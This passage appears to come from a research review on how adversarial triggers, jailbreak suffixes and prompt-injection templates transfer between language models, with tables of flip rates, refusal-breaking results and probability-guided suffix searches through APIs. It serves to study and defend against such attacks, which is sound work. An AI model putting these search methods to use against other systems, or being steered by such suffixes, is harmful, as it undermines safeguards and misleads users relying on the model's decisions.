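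| Seen model → target model | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM → BERT | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| BERT → LSTM | 41.3 | 25.3 |

As with SNLI, each class had its own trigger. BERT's clean accuracy was 92.9% on positive reviews and 91.2% on negative ones. If an attacker added the trigger for negative reviews to every review, accuracy on a balanced test set would fall by 22 points even if BERT labeled all the positive reviews correctly. So a trigger can transfer from one architecture to another and greatly reduce a good classifier's accuracy, at least when both models learned the same task from the same data.

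Triggers can also transfer between models trained on different data. Song and colleagues took triggers from an LSTM trained on SST-2 and tried them on another LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, which are longer. The second LSTM lost 28.9 points on positive reviews and 18.1 on negative ones.

### Pretrained models and random words

An attacker may not know the task. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) used only plain text from Wikipedia to search for triggers that made RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model, worse at predicting masked words. They then built classifiers for six tasks, including sentiment, fake news and hate speech. Each classifier learned its task from 16 or 64 examples per class and answered by filling in a masked word in a prompt. Some of the classifiers used RoBERTa-large, and others used BERT-large, which was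 not used in the search.

They report a success rate: the share of correct answers that flip under at least one of three triggers. The control was sets of three triggers made of random words. Averaged over the six tasks, the rates in percent are:

| Triggers | RoBERTa classifiers | BERT classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, three words | 12.4 | no test |
| Searched, three tokens | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| Random, five words | 17.7 | no test |
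| Searched, five tokens | 49.9 | 41.3 |

The searched rows show the version that accounts for the trigger's position relative to the masked word. Its three-token triggers are at least as effective on BERT as on RoBERTa, but its five-token triggers are somewhat less effective on BERT.

The December studies lacked a random control, which can matter a great deal. On SST-2, random five-word triggers flipped 33.0% of the RoBERTa classifiers' correct answers, more than half the rate for searched triggers (62.6%). On IMDB, random triggers flipped only 8.1%, against 43.7% for searched ones, so a control from one task can't stand in for a control from another. Xu and colleagues did not report results for random triggers on BERT. If BERT reacts to random words as RoBERTa does, the search accounts for about 24 of the 41 points.

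Counting the best of three triggers for each input also raises the success rates, which matters for two-label tasks. Suppose one trigger makes a fake-news classifier answer "real" to everything and another makes it answer "fake" to everything. Either trigger alone leaves an accuracy of 50% on a balanced test set, but the pair has a success rate of 100% because each originally correct answer flips under one of the two.

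Triggers can also fail to transfer between models with a shared origin if training has changed how the model produces its answer. Xu and colleagues adapted their search to conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, which use a separate output layer instead of filling in a masked word. The triggers came from RoBERTa-large, and the classifiers were built on the same model, but five-token triggers flipped an average of only 9.3% of correct answers, compared with 7.0% for random words.

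### From RoBERTa to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, extended this attack to larger models. They added a term to the search that favours tokens likely to follow one another, so the trigger looks less like gibberish. With one setting of that term, five-token triggers from RoBERTa-large flipped an average of 49.6% of correct answers on BERT-large, compared with 44.9% for the older method. With three-token triggers, the older method transferred better on five of the six tasks.

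They then tried the triggers on Llama 2, an open model from Meta that they had fine-tuned for each task, and on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API. On Llama 2, they report clearly higher success rates for the triggers than for random tokens. They give no random baseline for GPT-3.5.

The GPT-3.5 results also don't show directly how much accuracy fell. A success rate counts answers that go from right to wrong but ignores those that go from wrong to right. Let *a* be the accuracy without a trigger and *s* the share of correct answers that flip. The trigger then turns a share *as* of all answers from right to wrong, and at most it can correct all the 1 − *a* that were wrong before. So

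$$as-(1-a)\;\le\;\text{accuracy loss}\;\le\;as$$

Applied to the GPT-3.5 results, this gives the following limits:

| Task | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Correct answers that flip (%) | Possible change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 86.8 | 51.0 | −44.3 to −31.1 |
| SST-2 reviews | 92.5 | 23.8 | −22.0 to −14.5 |
| News topics | 68.1 | 62.1 | −42.3 to −10.4 |
| Hate speech | 68.6 | 39.9 | −27.4 to +4.0 |
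| Fake news | 54.9 | 64.2 | −35.2 to +9.9 |
| Fake reviews | 58.0 | 39.9 | −23.1 to +18.8 |

Accuracy must have fallen on the first three tasks but could have risen on the other three. The highest success rate in the table is for fake news, where GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance before the attack. A model that is guessing may change many of its answers after any change to the prompt.

In the Llama 2 test, an answer counted as correct only if the right label appeared among the first five tokens, and Xu and Wang used the same setting for GPT-3.5. A trigger could therefore succeed by making the model open with a remark about the odd text and fail to give a label in time, rather than by making it choose a wrong label.

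On two sentiment datasets, triggers from RoBERTa, a masked-word model from 2019, lowered a commercial chat model's score by at least 14.5 points and 31.1 points. Without a random baseline, it is unclear whether five arbitrary tokens in the same place would have lowered it much less.

### Broken refusals

Much of the work on transfer in chat models concerns refusals rather than accuracy. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, and Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that triggers could overcome this training in models that had not been used to find them. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024).

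They searched for three triggers on each of three groups of seen models, made up of Vicuna and Guanaco models. They then measured the change in the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully, as judged by a separate classifier. The search used the same 25 requests, which favoured the triggers because they had to transfer to a new model but not to new requests.

The results were inconsistent. Triggers from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the two groups made up only of Vicuna models also affected Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5-7B was resistant to the triggers. The average change was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Meade and colleagues set negative changes to zero before averaging, so an average of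 zero means no trigger raised the rate.

Next they searched for triggers on the six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs. Again they found no consistent transfer, not even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But many of these searches had hardly worked. Triggers found on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. A trigger with so little effect on the model it was found on has almost no effect to transfer, so these cases are better evidence of how hard the search is than of whether triggers transfer.

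Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on both results because a company may have changed its model or added filters without telling anyone. They do not rule out triggers that work on preference-trained models, but claim that the existing search does not find such triggers reliably.

A trigger that pushes a model in one direction can succeed on every request in a refusal test, because the model should refuse them all. In a balanced test with two labels, a trigger that pushes every answer to one label still leaves half of them right. To lower accuracy further, it has to make the model err in different directions on different inputs.

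Refusal and accuracy can also change separately within one model. A chat model may stop refusing but still classify reviews as well as before, or keep refusing but misread them. The zero for Llama2-7B-Chat is therefore no evidence that it would stay accurate under the December suffixes. Xu and Wang did get wrong answers from classifiers built on Llama 2, though they had first fine-tuned it for the tasks.

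### Distractions for reasoning models

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) reports that irrelevant sentences found on a weaker proxy model also made stronger reasoning models err more often on maths problems. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to identify a sentence as irrelevant, but this doesn't always prevent errors.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, used misleading hints instead. They trained a single model to play two parts: it writes a plausible but misleading hint for a maths problem, and it tries to solve the problem in spite of the hint. For a problem *q* and a hint *h*, the hint earns

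$$\text{reward}(q,h)=\hat p(q)-\hat p(q,h)$$

where the first term is the share of attempts that succeed without the hint and the second is the share that succeed with it. In the default set-up the model makes eight attempts at each problem without a hint and eight with each hint. If seven succeed without it and two with it, the reward is 0.625.

Unlike CalCE, this reward measures lost accuracy directly. It needs no access to probabilities, so it avoids the null prompt and the competition between label spellings. However, each evaluation of a hint requires several complete solutions.

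Hints from the 4B model, trained from Qwen3-4B, lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points. This drop is small compared with the losses in the older classifiers, but the targets were far stronger than the model that wrote the hints. The small model wrote new hints for each problem, typically half-true steps towards a solution rather than noise. The attack therefore transferred a learned way of misleading a solver. It did not rely on a single string, so it is not a trigger in the sense used in the December studies.

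Zhang and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant text hurt their models' performance. Training Qwen3-4B against misleading hints did not help on GSMIR, a set of maths problems with distracting information, where its degradation score was 2.96 before training and 3.05 afterwards. On a version of the exam benchmark MMLU with added distractors, the score improved from 9.39 to 4.91. These results suggest that vulnerability to irrelevant text is partly separate from vulnerability to misleading text.

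### Typed decision models

The newest cross-model tests concern typed decision models, and most start from Jev, a closed TypeSafe model available only through an API. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev with twelve methods, from misspellings to open commands, and used the probabilities it returned to guide the search. They made each edit for one question. A language model then reviewed the 7,802 edits, and they kept the 5,586 for which the original answer still held.

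The kind of text made an enormous difference on Jev:

| Change to the request | Correct decisions that flip (%) |
|---|---|
| Identical request, sent again | 0.17 |
| Synonyms, a paraphrase, or a new order of options | at most 9.1 |
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2 |
| A direct command to give a wrong answer | 92.0 |
| All twelve methods together | 46.3 |

Irrelevant background was hard to test. Hu and colleagues discarded 57% of these edits during review because text meant to be irrelevant to the question had changed its answer.

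They then sent the same edits to eight open decision models without searching again. The edits flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of correct decisions, depending on the model, so at least one model that played no part in the search was more vulnerable than Jev. This is impressive transfer, but the rates combine all twelve methods. A command or a bad argument may work on all eight models because they all respond to such edits, whichever model the attacker practised on. The search did help on Jev itself, where a first attempt flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2% in a sample of 465 pairs of question and method. Measuring how much of that gain carries over would require the same comparison on each of the open models.

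Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, left arguments and commands out of their main transfer test, which makes it a cleaner one. They used Jev to build 10,093 edits to characters, words, sentences and sensor readings, for 1,332 questions, and tried them unchanged on five other models. They also asked two outside language models to answer each edited question, without showing them the reference answer. An edit passed the check only if both still got the answer right. The rates below are the percentages of correctly answered questions that flip under at least one edit:

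| Model | Any edit | Edits that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (seen) | 69.7 | 36.6 |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 |

The check removes 47% of the successes on Jev, 42% on Bosun, and between 59% and 74% on the other four models. An edit that changes the correct answer should change the decision of every competent model, so without filtering, such edits look like attacks that transfer exceptionally well.

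However, the check can also err in the other direction. It throws out any edit that fools one of the two outside models, and those may be the edits that transfer most widely. The true rates on the five targets probably lie between the two columns. The review by Hu and colleagues is less prone to this error, because the reviewing model only had to judge whether a given reference answer still held, not find the answer itself.

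Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In one task, models use sensor readings to judge statements about a robot arm, such as whether its grip is secure. Edits that were fitted to Jev and passed the check flipped 68.2% of Jev's correct decisions on this task, but at most 7.3% of any other model's. On SST-2 reviews with "positive" and "negative" as options, they flipped 73.5% of Jev's correct decisions and between 16.7% and 38.8% of the other models'.

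Lan and colleagues optimised each attack image against three models at once, but these gradient-based attacks still transferred weakly to many models. They also tested four fixed text templates for prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material the model is asked to judge. Only the wrong answer named in a template changes from one question to the next, so the templates are closer to triggers than the other edits are. At least one template, in one of two positions, flipped 22.5% of correct decisions on KEV and 86.3% on OpenJEV. No template was the strongest on every model.

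Edits that had fooled several of the six models were also tested on 24 others. All 24 made errors, though this selection favours edits that transfer. GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M resisted the edits best, changing its decision on only 11.4% of them, but under prompt injection it gave the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time.

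## Why a trigger carries over to another model or fails to

A trigger that transfers must exploit something the two models share. That could be patterns in their training data, a weak bias towards certain label words, similar internal representations, or how much attention they give a suffix relative to the rest of the prompt. A single trigger can exploit more than one of these. The evidence on internal representations and attention comes mostly from experiments on refusals, so it may not apply to triggers that lower accuracy.

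### Words that go with one label

Wallace and colleagues tested the training-data explanation on the SNLI sentence pairs. For each word *w* in the second sentences, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label *y*, which can be written as

$$\text{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

PMI is high when a word occurs with a label more often than chance would predict. Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are. The PMI between that word and the contradiction label is then ln 2.7 ≈ 0.99.

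If triggers exploit such associations, trigger words should have a high PMI with the label they push towards, and high-PMI words should work as triggers without any search. Both predictions held for contradictions. All ten listed trigger words for contradiction ranked above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" ranked first. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the second sentence cut the DA classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to less than 4%. The word "tv" has no logical bearing on whether one sentence follows from another, so the classifier had evidently learned a quirk of the dataset.

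The match is poorer for entailment, where four of the ten trigger words ranked below the 70th percentile. Triggers also mostly failed to push predictions towards that label. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed string can't increase the overlap in a particular pair.

Word associations explain even less in reading comprehension, where the trigger contains an answer chosen by the attacker. Here are the percentages of questions on which the BiDAF model gave that answer:

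| Text added to the passage | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer alone | 0.6 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 16.9 |
| Chosen answer among high-PMI words | 0.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Searched trigger | 31.6 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

When Wallace and colleagues cut each question given to BiDAF down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on all "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of "why" questions. BiDAF seems to select a phrase of the type that matches the question word, such as a date for "when". Other models trained on the same questions could well learn the same shortcut.

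Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, 2026) compared two triggers for sentiment, one found by search and one built from word counts. For the second, they took three of the most frequent words in negative reviews, leaving out common ones such as "film", and put them in front of positive reviews. Accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.38. The searched trigger lowered it to 0.09, so the word-count trigger produced about two thirds of the searched trigger's drop in accuracy.

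But one of the three frequent words was "bad". Adding "bad" to the start of a review makes it partly negative, so a model that changes its answer may be reading the review sensibly. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem in fact-checking, where 8 of 18 top triggers were negation words that reversed the meaning of the claim. These changed answers can be mistaken for transfer, as with the edits that Lan and colleagues filtered out.

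Associations in task data also can't fully explain why triggers transfer. Xu and colleagues searched for their triggers on plain Wikipedia text, without task labels, and the triggers still flipped answers on six tasks.

### A lean towards one label word

A string might instead make a model more likely to answer "no", whatever the question. The model would process the input as before, but its weak preference between the label words would shift. This would explain why Phi-1.5 seems to switch from one constant answer to the other, and why several different suffixes produce the same switch.

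The suffixes in *FlipJev* need particular words in a particular order to work. Every altered version flipped at most 4% of held-out documents, compared with 43% for the originals. Eight of the nine suffixes contain "no" or "false", and "false" is the name of the negative option in one type of question. But if the word "no" were enough to tip the model, its effect should have survived a change of order.

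Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that triggers act on the choice between words. Their triggers worked on classifiers that answer by predicting a label word, but had hardly more effect than random words on classifiers conventionally fine-tuned with a separate output layer. Both kinds were built on the model used to find the triggers. However, the conventional fine-tuning may also have changed how the rest of the model processes the trigger.

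The suffixes from Phi-1.5 seem to push TinyLlama towards "yes" on BoolQ and towards "no" on MRPC, so a bias towards one word can't be the same on every task.

A blank input would not separate this explanation from the first, because a word tied to contradictions in the training data could also shift the answer when there is nothing else to read. Reversing the question would. Suppose a tester gives a model a positive review and asks about it in two ways. The explanations predict these answers:

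| | "Is this review positive?" | "Is this review negative?" |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | yes | no |
| Trigger tied to negative reviews | no | yes |
| Trigger tied to the word "no" | no | no |

If the trigger still pushes the model toward the same class after the label words are swapped, it acts as evidence about the review, but if it pushes toward the same word, it acts on the label. This test would suit the December suffixes, since all three models answer with label words. The SNLI classifiers have one output per class and no label words, so a preference between words can't explain their errors.

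### Similar internal representations

Models trained on similar text may represent it in similar ways, so a string that misleads one could mislead another. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed a geometric version of this idea in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They suggested that a gibberish trigger may have an internal vector close to those of the harmful text it was fitted to produce, so the model continues as if it had read that text.

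One study examined the trigger that makes GPT-2 write racist text. It averaged the final-layer vectors of the trigger's tokens, did the same for several groups of sentences, and used UMAP to reduce the 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. The trigger was closest on average to racist text, including text not used to find the trigger.

Two other triggers, fitted to anti-vaccination and flat-Earth texts, had vectors close to those of sentences on both sides of each debate. GPT-2 sometimes generated arguments for vaccination or a round Earth when given these triggers. The vectors therefore seem to capture the topic more than the opinion, which is not very surprising because all three triggers contain words about their topic.

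Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. They also took all their vectors from GPT-2, so the distances don't show whether a trigger occupies a similar place in another model. The racist trigger did work on Meta's OPT-350M, but they left classification out of the geometric analysis.

Different models use different vectors for the same things. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on images transferred well between image classifiers, while attacks fitted to one classifier's internal layers failed on others with an identical architecture. Soft prompts, which consist of learned vectors rather than tokens, worked only on the language model that produced them. A useful comparison between models therefore has to measure each model's response in terms of its own internal vectors.

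Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, did this for refusals. They took a model's average internal vector for harmful requests and subtracted its average for harmless ones. The result, *v*, is the model's refusal direction. If $a_i$ is the vector for harmful request *i*, and $a_{ij}$ the vector once suffix *j* follows it, then

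$$\text{push}_{ij}=\langle a_i,v\rangle-\langle a_{ij},v\rangle$$

measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing. They also measured how strongly the request pointed towards refusal to begin with ($\langle a_i,v\rangle$) and how far the suffix moved the vector at right angles to *v*.

On each of four models, they searched for 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. That gave 990,000 combinations per model. A logistic regression estimated how each quantity was related to success. The coefficients below are changes in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation, and "n.s." marks those that were not statistically significant:

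| Model | Initial lean towards refusal | Push away from refusal | Shift at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B → Llama-3.2-1B | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) |

On Qwen2.5, a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by about 21 (*e*<sup>3.05</sup>) when the other quantities are at their averages. For suffixes from Llama 3.2 tried on Qwen2.5, the factor is 3.8. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one matters much less, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.65.

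Only the last two rows concern transfer between models, and each is based on 9,900 combinations. Suffixes from Qwen2.5 succeeded so rarely on Llama 3.2 that Ball and colleagues found no significant effects. The push is also close to a description of success, since a model that has moved away from refusing is less likely to refuse. The coefficients don't explain why a suffix found on Llama 3.2 moves Qwen2.5 in the same direction.

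The result may not carry over to accuracy, because pushing every input the same way is enough to break refusals but not to make a model misclassify both positive and negative reviews. A comparable study of accuracy would start from the average difference between how each model represents positive and negative reviews, then measure how a suffix shifts the representations of each.

### Suffixes that capture attention

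Attention is the step in which a language model brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied 1,200 suffixes found on Gemma2-2B. Each suffix came between a harmful request and the chat template's closing tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply.

Researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the last few tokens before the reply, and attacks that had succeeded consistently failed. They then copied the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. The suffix therefore works mainly through those tokens.

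To measure its influence there, they split the attention output *Y* at the final token into the parts contributed by different stretches of the prompt. For a stretch *T* that contributes $Y_T$, the dominance score is

$$D_T=\frac{\langle Y_T,\,Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a suffix that scores 0.8 accounts for four fifths of the output in that layer. The suffixes found by search scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and in successful attacks the request had very little influence.

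Suffixes with higher scores also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer with the clearest relationship. Each test used a single model, so the correlation concerns transfer to new requests, not to new models.

A defence based on this finding gives further evidence that attention matters. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to a tenth of their size. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on the exam benchmark MMLU fell by no more than one point.

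A similar effect could lower accuracy. The December suffixes come directly before the answer prefix, where the model predicts the label. If a suffix dominated attention at that point, the review or question would lose its influence and the model would tend to give every input the same label, though dominance alone wouldn't determine which one.

The little evidence from classification is not encouraging. Subhash and colleagues found a five-token trigger that cut the accuracy of a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. They expected the model to give the trigger disproportionate attention but found no conclusive evidence that it did. They examined only the attention weights, while the dominance score also reflects the size of the vectors being weighted, so the two results don't directly conflict. Still, a trigger can apparently cause a large drop in accuracy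 without an obvious effect on attention weights.

### Different tokenizers

Each model family tends to have its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A suffix of four tokens on Qwen2 may become seven on TinyLlama, with boundaries in different places, so the target model receives a different token sequence from the one the search produced.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, studied transfer with helpful prompts rather than attacks. They used AutoPrompt to find five-token strings that make a model complete a fact, such as a person's place of birth, and tested the strings on 15 models. Prompts found on BERT-base gave 50.1% accuracy on that model but averaged 26.9% over all 15. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score about the same as that average.

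Prompts transferred much better within a family. BERT-large reached 47.0% with prompts from BERT-base, against 49.5% with its own. The smallest GPT-2 model reached only 4.7%, but it reached only 11.4% with its own prompts, so part of the gap is due to GPT-2 being poor at this task.

AutoPrompt can join pieces of words into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which other tokenizers may split differently. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore expected prompts with more real words to transfer better. To test this, they compared ordinary prompts with ones from a mixed search, in which one model proposes candidates and another chooses among them:

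| Models used in the search | Real words (%) | Average accuracy on 15 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.7 | 26.9 |
| BERT-base and T5-large | 86.0 | 29.5 |
| BERT-base and GPT-2 medium | 88.6 | 27.0 |

The prompts with the most real words transferred hardly better than those from BERT alone. Real words may help, but they are not enough.

A trigger can transfer to a model with a different tokenizer. The reading-comprehension triggers of Wallace and colleagues had some success on a model that reads individual characters. None of these experiments changes only the tokenizer, so they can't show how much the tokenizer contributes when a transfer fails.

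### Different wrappers and fine-tuning

The text around a trigger can change its effect even when the model stays the same. Wallace and colleagues moved their reading-comprehension triggers from the start of the passage to the end. The success rate on BiDAF fell from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when" questions but rose from 31.6% to 37.4% for "why" questions.

The attention experiments suggest that a suffix acts through the tokens that follow it. In the reinforcement-learning study of December 2025, those tokens differed between models because each model had its own chat template. When a suffix from Qwen2 has little effect on TinyLlama, the cause could therefore be TinyLlama itself or its template. Running the suffix on Qwen2 inside TinyLlama's template would help to distinguish the two.

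The effect of fine-tuning is just as hard to isolate. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which they describe as more aligned, transferred better to Qwen2.5 than the other way round. But the models also differ in size, training data and tokenizer. Meade and colleagues likewise found little reliable transfer to preference-trained models. Both results concern refusals, which can change without a change in accuracy.

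### Over-fitting and fluent triggers

A search can also exploit quirks found only in the model it is run on. Wallace and colleagues saw signs of this when they fitted a trigger for "who" questions to two versions of BiDAF trained from different random starting points. This trigger succeeded less often on the original BiDAF than one fitted to that model alone (34.4% against 48.3%), but more often on all three other models.

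*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes the same explanation for transfer between harmful requests, that suffixes fitted too closely to their original request work less well on others. Its defence, which pushes internal representations apart, cut this kind of transfer from 51.3% to 1.8%. That fits the idea that representations matter for transfer, but the figures again concern refusals and new requests, not accuracy on new models.

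Using more than one model in the search doesn't reliably prevent over-fitting. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts found using T5-large and GPT-2 medium together averaged 16.0% accuracy, compared with 18.9% for prompts from T5-large alone. Prompts from larger models also tended to lose more accuracy on other models (a correlation of 0.6), but the researchers had no clear explanation for this.

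Fluent triggers might transfer better mainly because they should over-fit less. All these models learned English, so a trigger that reads like English should depend less on the quirks of any one of them. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested a version of this claim by comparing machine-found prompts with handwritten ones for the same facts. Prompts closer in meaning to the handwritten ones worked better on the model used in the search, with a correlation above 0.9. But the prompts found using both BERT and T5, which transferred best, were less similar to the handwritten ones than prompts found using BERT alone.

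The prompts that transferred best also depended less on word order. After shuffling, they kept 27.9% of their original accuracy, compared with 23.0% for prompts from BERT alone. Fluent English depends heavily on word order, so this result doesn't suggest that fluency helps transfer either. The result comes from a single task, and Rakotonirina and colleagues do not claim that any of these properties causes transfer.

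Results from attacks are also mixed on whether fluency helps a trigger transfer. The fluency term in Xu and Wang's search helped transfer with five-token triggers but mostly not with three-token ones. Arockiaraj and colleagues found readable three-word triggers that lowered accuracy on positive reviews to as low as 0.04 on the model used in the search. This shows that a fluent trigger can be strong, but not that it transfers.

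One fluent trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Most people would also hesitate to call a review positive if it began with those words. A fluent trigger can therefore seem to transfer better because its meaning bears on the answer. A fair comparison would need fluent and gibberish triggers that do equal damage on the model they were built on and leave the correct answer unchanged for a human reader.

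## Confidence returned by an API, as a search signal and as a warning

The explanations of transfer rely on probabilities and internal vectors, which an outside tester often can't get. An API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a company's model, may return a probability for every answer or only text. What the API returns limits both what a tester can measure and how well an attacker can search, because they use the same numbers.

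### What an outside tester can see

| The interface returns | A tester can compute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all tokens | Accuracy, margin, total probability on the labels, CalLogP, ECE | Nothing that these measures need |
| Log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens | The same measures, as long as every label is on the list | Exact values for labels that are not on the list |
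| A probability for each option | Accuracy, margin, ECE | The probability of anything that is not an option |
| A confidence stated in words | Accuracy, and the ECE of the stated numbers | The probabilities of the other labels |
| Text alone | Accuracy, and how often repeated answers agree | A confidence for any single answer |

Obadinma and Zhu (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that many leading models give no direct access to their internal information, so users can only estimate confidence from the text. The form of the output can also differ between products with the same base model. OpenAI's Luna Decisions returns a probability for each option, while GPT-6 Luna wrote its choice as text when Li and colleagues tested both.

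An API that returns only the most likely tokens may omit a probability that contextual calibration requires. Suppose it lists five tokens and the fifth has a probability of 0.01. Any unlisted token then has a probability of at most 0.01. After a bare "The answer is:", "positive" might have a probability of 0.0001 and so be missing from the list. If its probability after a review is 0.40, its calibrated score is ln(0.40/0.0001) = 8.29, but the tester can tell only that the score is at least ln(0.40/0.01) = 3.69. The change caused by a suffix is easier to measure because the probability after the bare prompt cancels. However, a strong suffix may push the correct label off the list, and the tester then has only a lower bound on the damage.

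Option probabilities avoid one weakness of CalLogP, which can rise just because a model has become more likely to write any label. A typed decision model puts all its probability on the options, so if a suffix lowers the correct option's probability, the combined probability of the other options must rise by the same amount.

With text alone, a tester can repeat a request and count how often each label comes up, provided that the model varies its answers. For a label with probability *p*, the share found in *n* answers has a standard error of

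$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Estimating a probability near *p* = 0.5 from text answers takes about 200 answers to reach a standard error of 0.035. *FlipJev* reports that Jev's probabilities vary by 0.03 to 0.04 across identical requests that contain an attack. One query to Jev can therefore measure a probability about as precisely as 200 text answers, a large advantage for an attacker who has to compare thousands of suffixes.

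### Searching with option probabilities

The search in *FlipJev* used only the option probabilities that Jev returns. The paper first tested common prompt injections, such as a plain request to give the wrong answer. In 10,240 paired tests on emails, none of these fixed texts flipped a correct decision. Five of the same strategies also flipped none of the 264 held-out documents in nine classification datasets. These tests alone would have made Jev look very robust.

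The researchers then ran one search for each of the nine datasets. The search kept a pool of the best suffixes so far, made new ones by changing a few words, and tried each new suffix on ten training documents. The correct answer to every document was "yes", and a suffix's score was the average probability of "no". A search could test up to 5,000 suffixes, which would take 50,000 queries, or roughly an hour at the speed the study reports.

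The probabilities are most useful early in the search, when no suffix has flipped an answer yet. A suffix that raises the average probability of "no" from 0.02 to 0.06 changes none of the ten answers, so it has no effect on accuracy, but it triples the probability score and the search can build on it. The starting text flipped none of the held-out documents, while the finished suffixes flipped 114 of the 264, or 43%. Two searches never brought the average above 0.5, but their suffixes still flipped 10% of the held-out documents.

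The researchers measured the 43% only on documents for which Jev had correctly answered "yes" with a probability of at least 0.8, so it is not the loss of accuracy on an ordinary test set. Suppose half the documents in a test set have "yes" as their answer, Jev gets all of them right without a suffix, and the suffix does no harm to the others. Accuracy would then fall by about 22 points.

Next, the researchers tried each suffix on the other eight datasets without searching again. Each dataset had its own question, such as whether a news text was about sports or a patent was about chemistry, so this tested transfer to new tasks on one model. Across the 72 pairs of datasets, a suffix flipped the model's answer for 18% of documents on average, and in 11 pairs it did so for at least half.

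One suffix, found on full scientific papers, flipped 50% of held-out documents there but 90% to 100% on five other datasets. These five pairs contain more than a third of all the flips in the comparison. Without this suffix, the average flip rate over the remaining 64 pairs is at most 13%, so most suffixes transferred weakly between tasks.

Text length may be only part of the explanation. A suffix that can outweigh a long paper might easily outweigh a short news text, but the shortest texts in the study, single questions of about 15 tokens, are not among the five datasets. All nine tasks also had "yes" as the correct answer, so shifting the model's answers towards "no" could succeed on all of them.

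A further test suggests that this push depends on the form of the question. Jev can judge whether a statement is true, or it can choose among named options. The researchers searched with each form on two of the datasets and measured how many held-out answers flipped:

| Form used in the search | True-or-false answers that flip (%) | Named-option answers that flip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 72 | 0 |
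| Named options | 3 | 37 |

The suffixes could transfer from scientific papers to patents but hardly ever from one form of question to the other, even when the document stayed the same. If they had stopped Jev from understanding the document, they should have damaged its answers to both forms, so the result fits better with a bias towards one answer. Developers could ask each question in both forms and treat disagreement between the answers as a possible warning sign, though an attacker who knew about the check could search for suffixes that work against both forms at once.

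### Searching with a confidence stated in words

Obadinma and Zhu searched with a much weaker signal, the confidence percentage that a model states beside its answer. They aimed to lower this percentage and recorded wrong answers as a side effect. They added each trigger to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, so an attacker would need more access than someone who only writes the text that the model judges.

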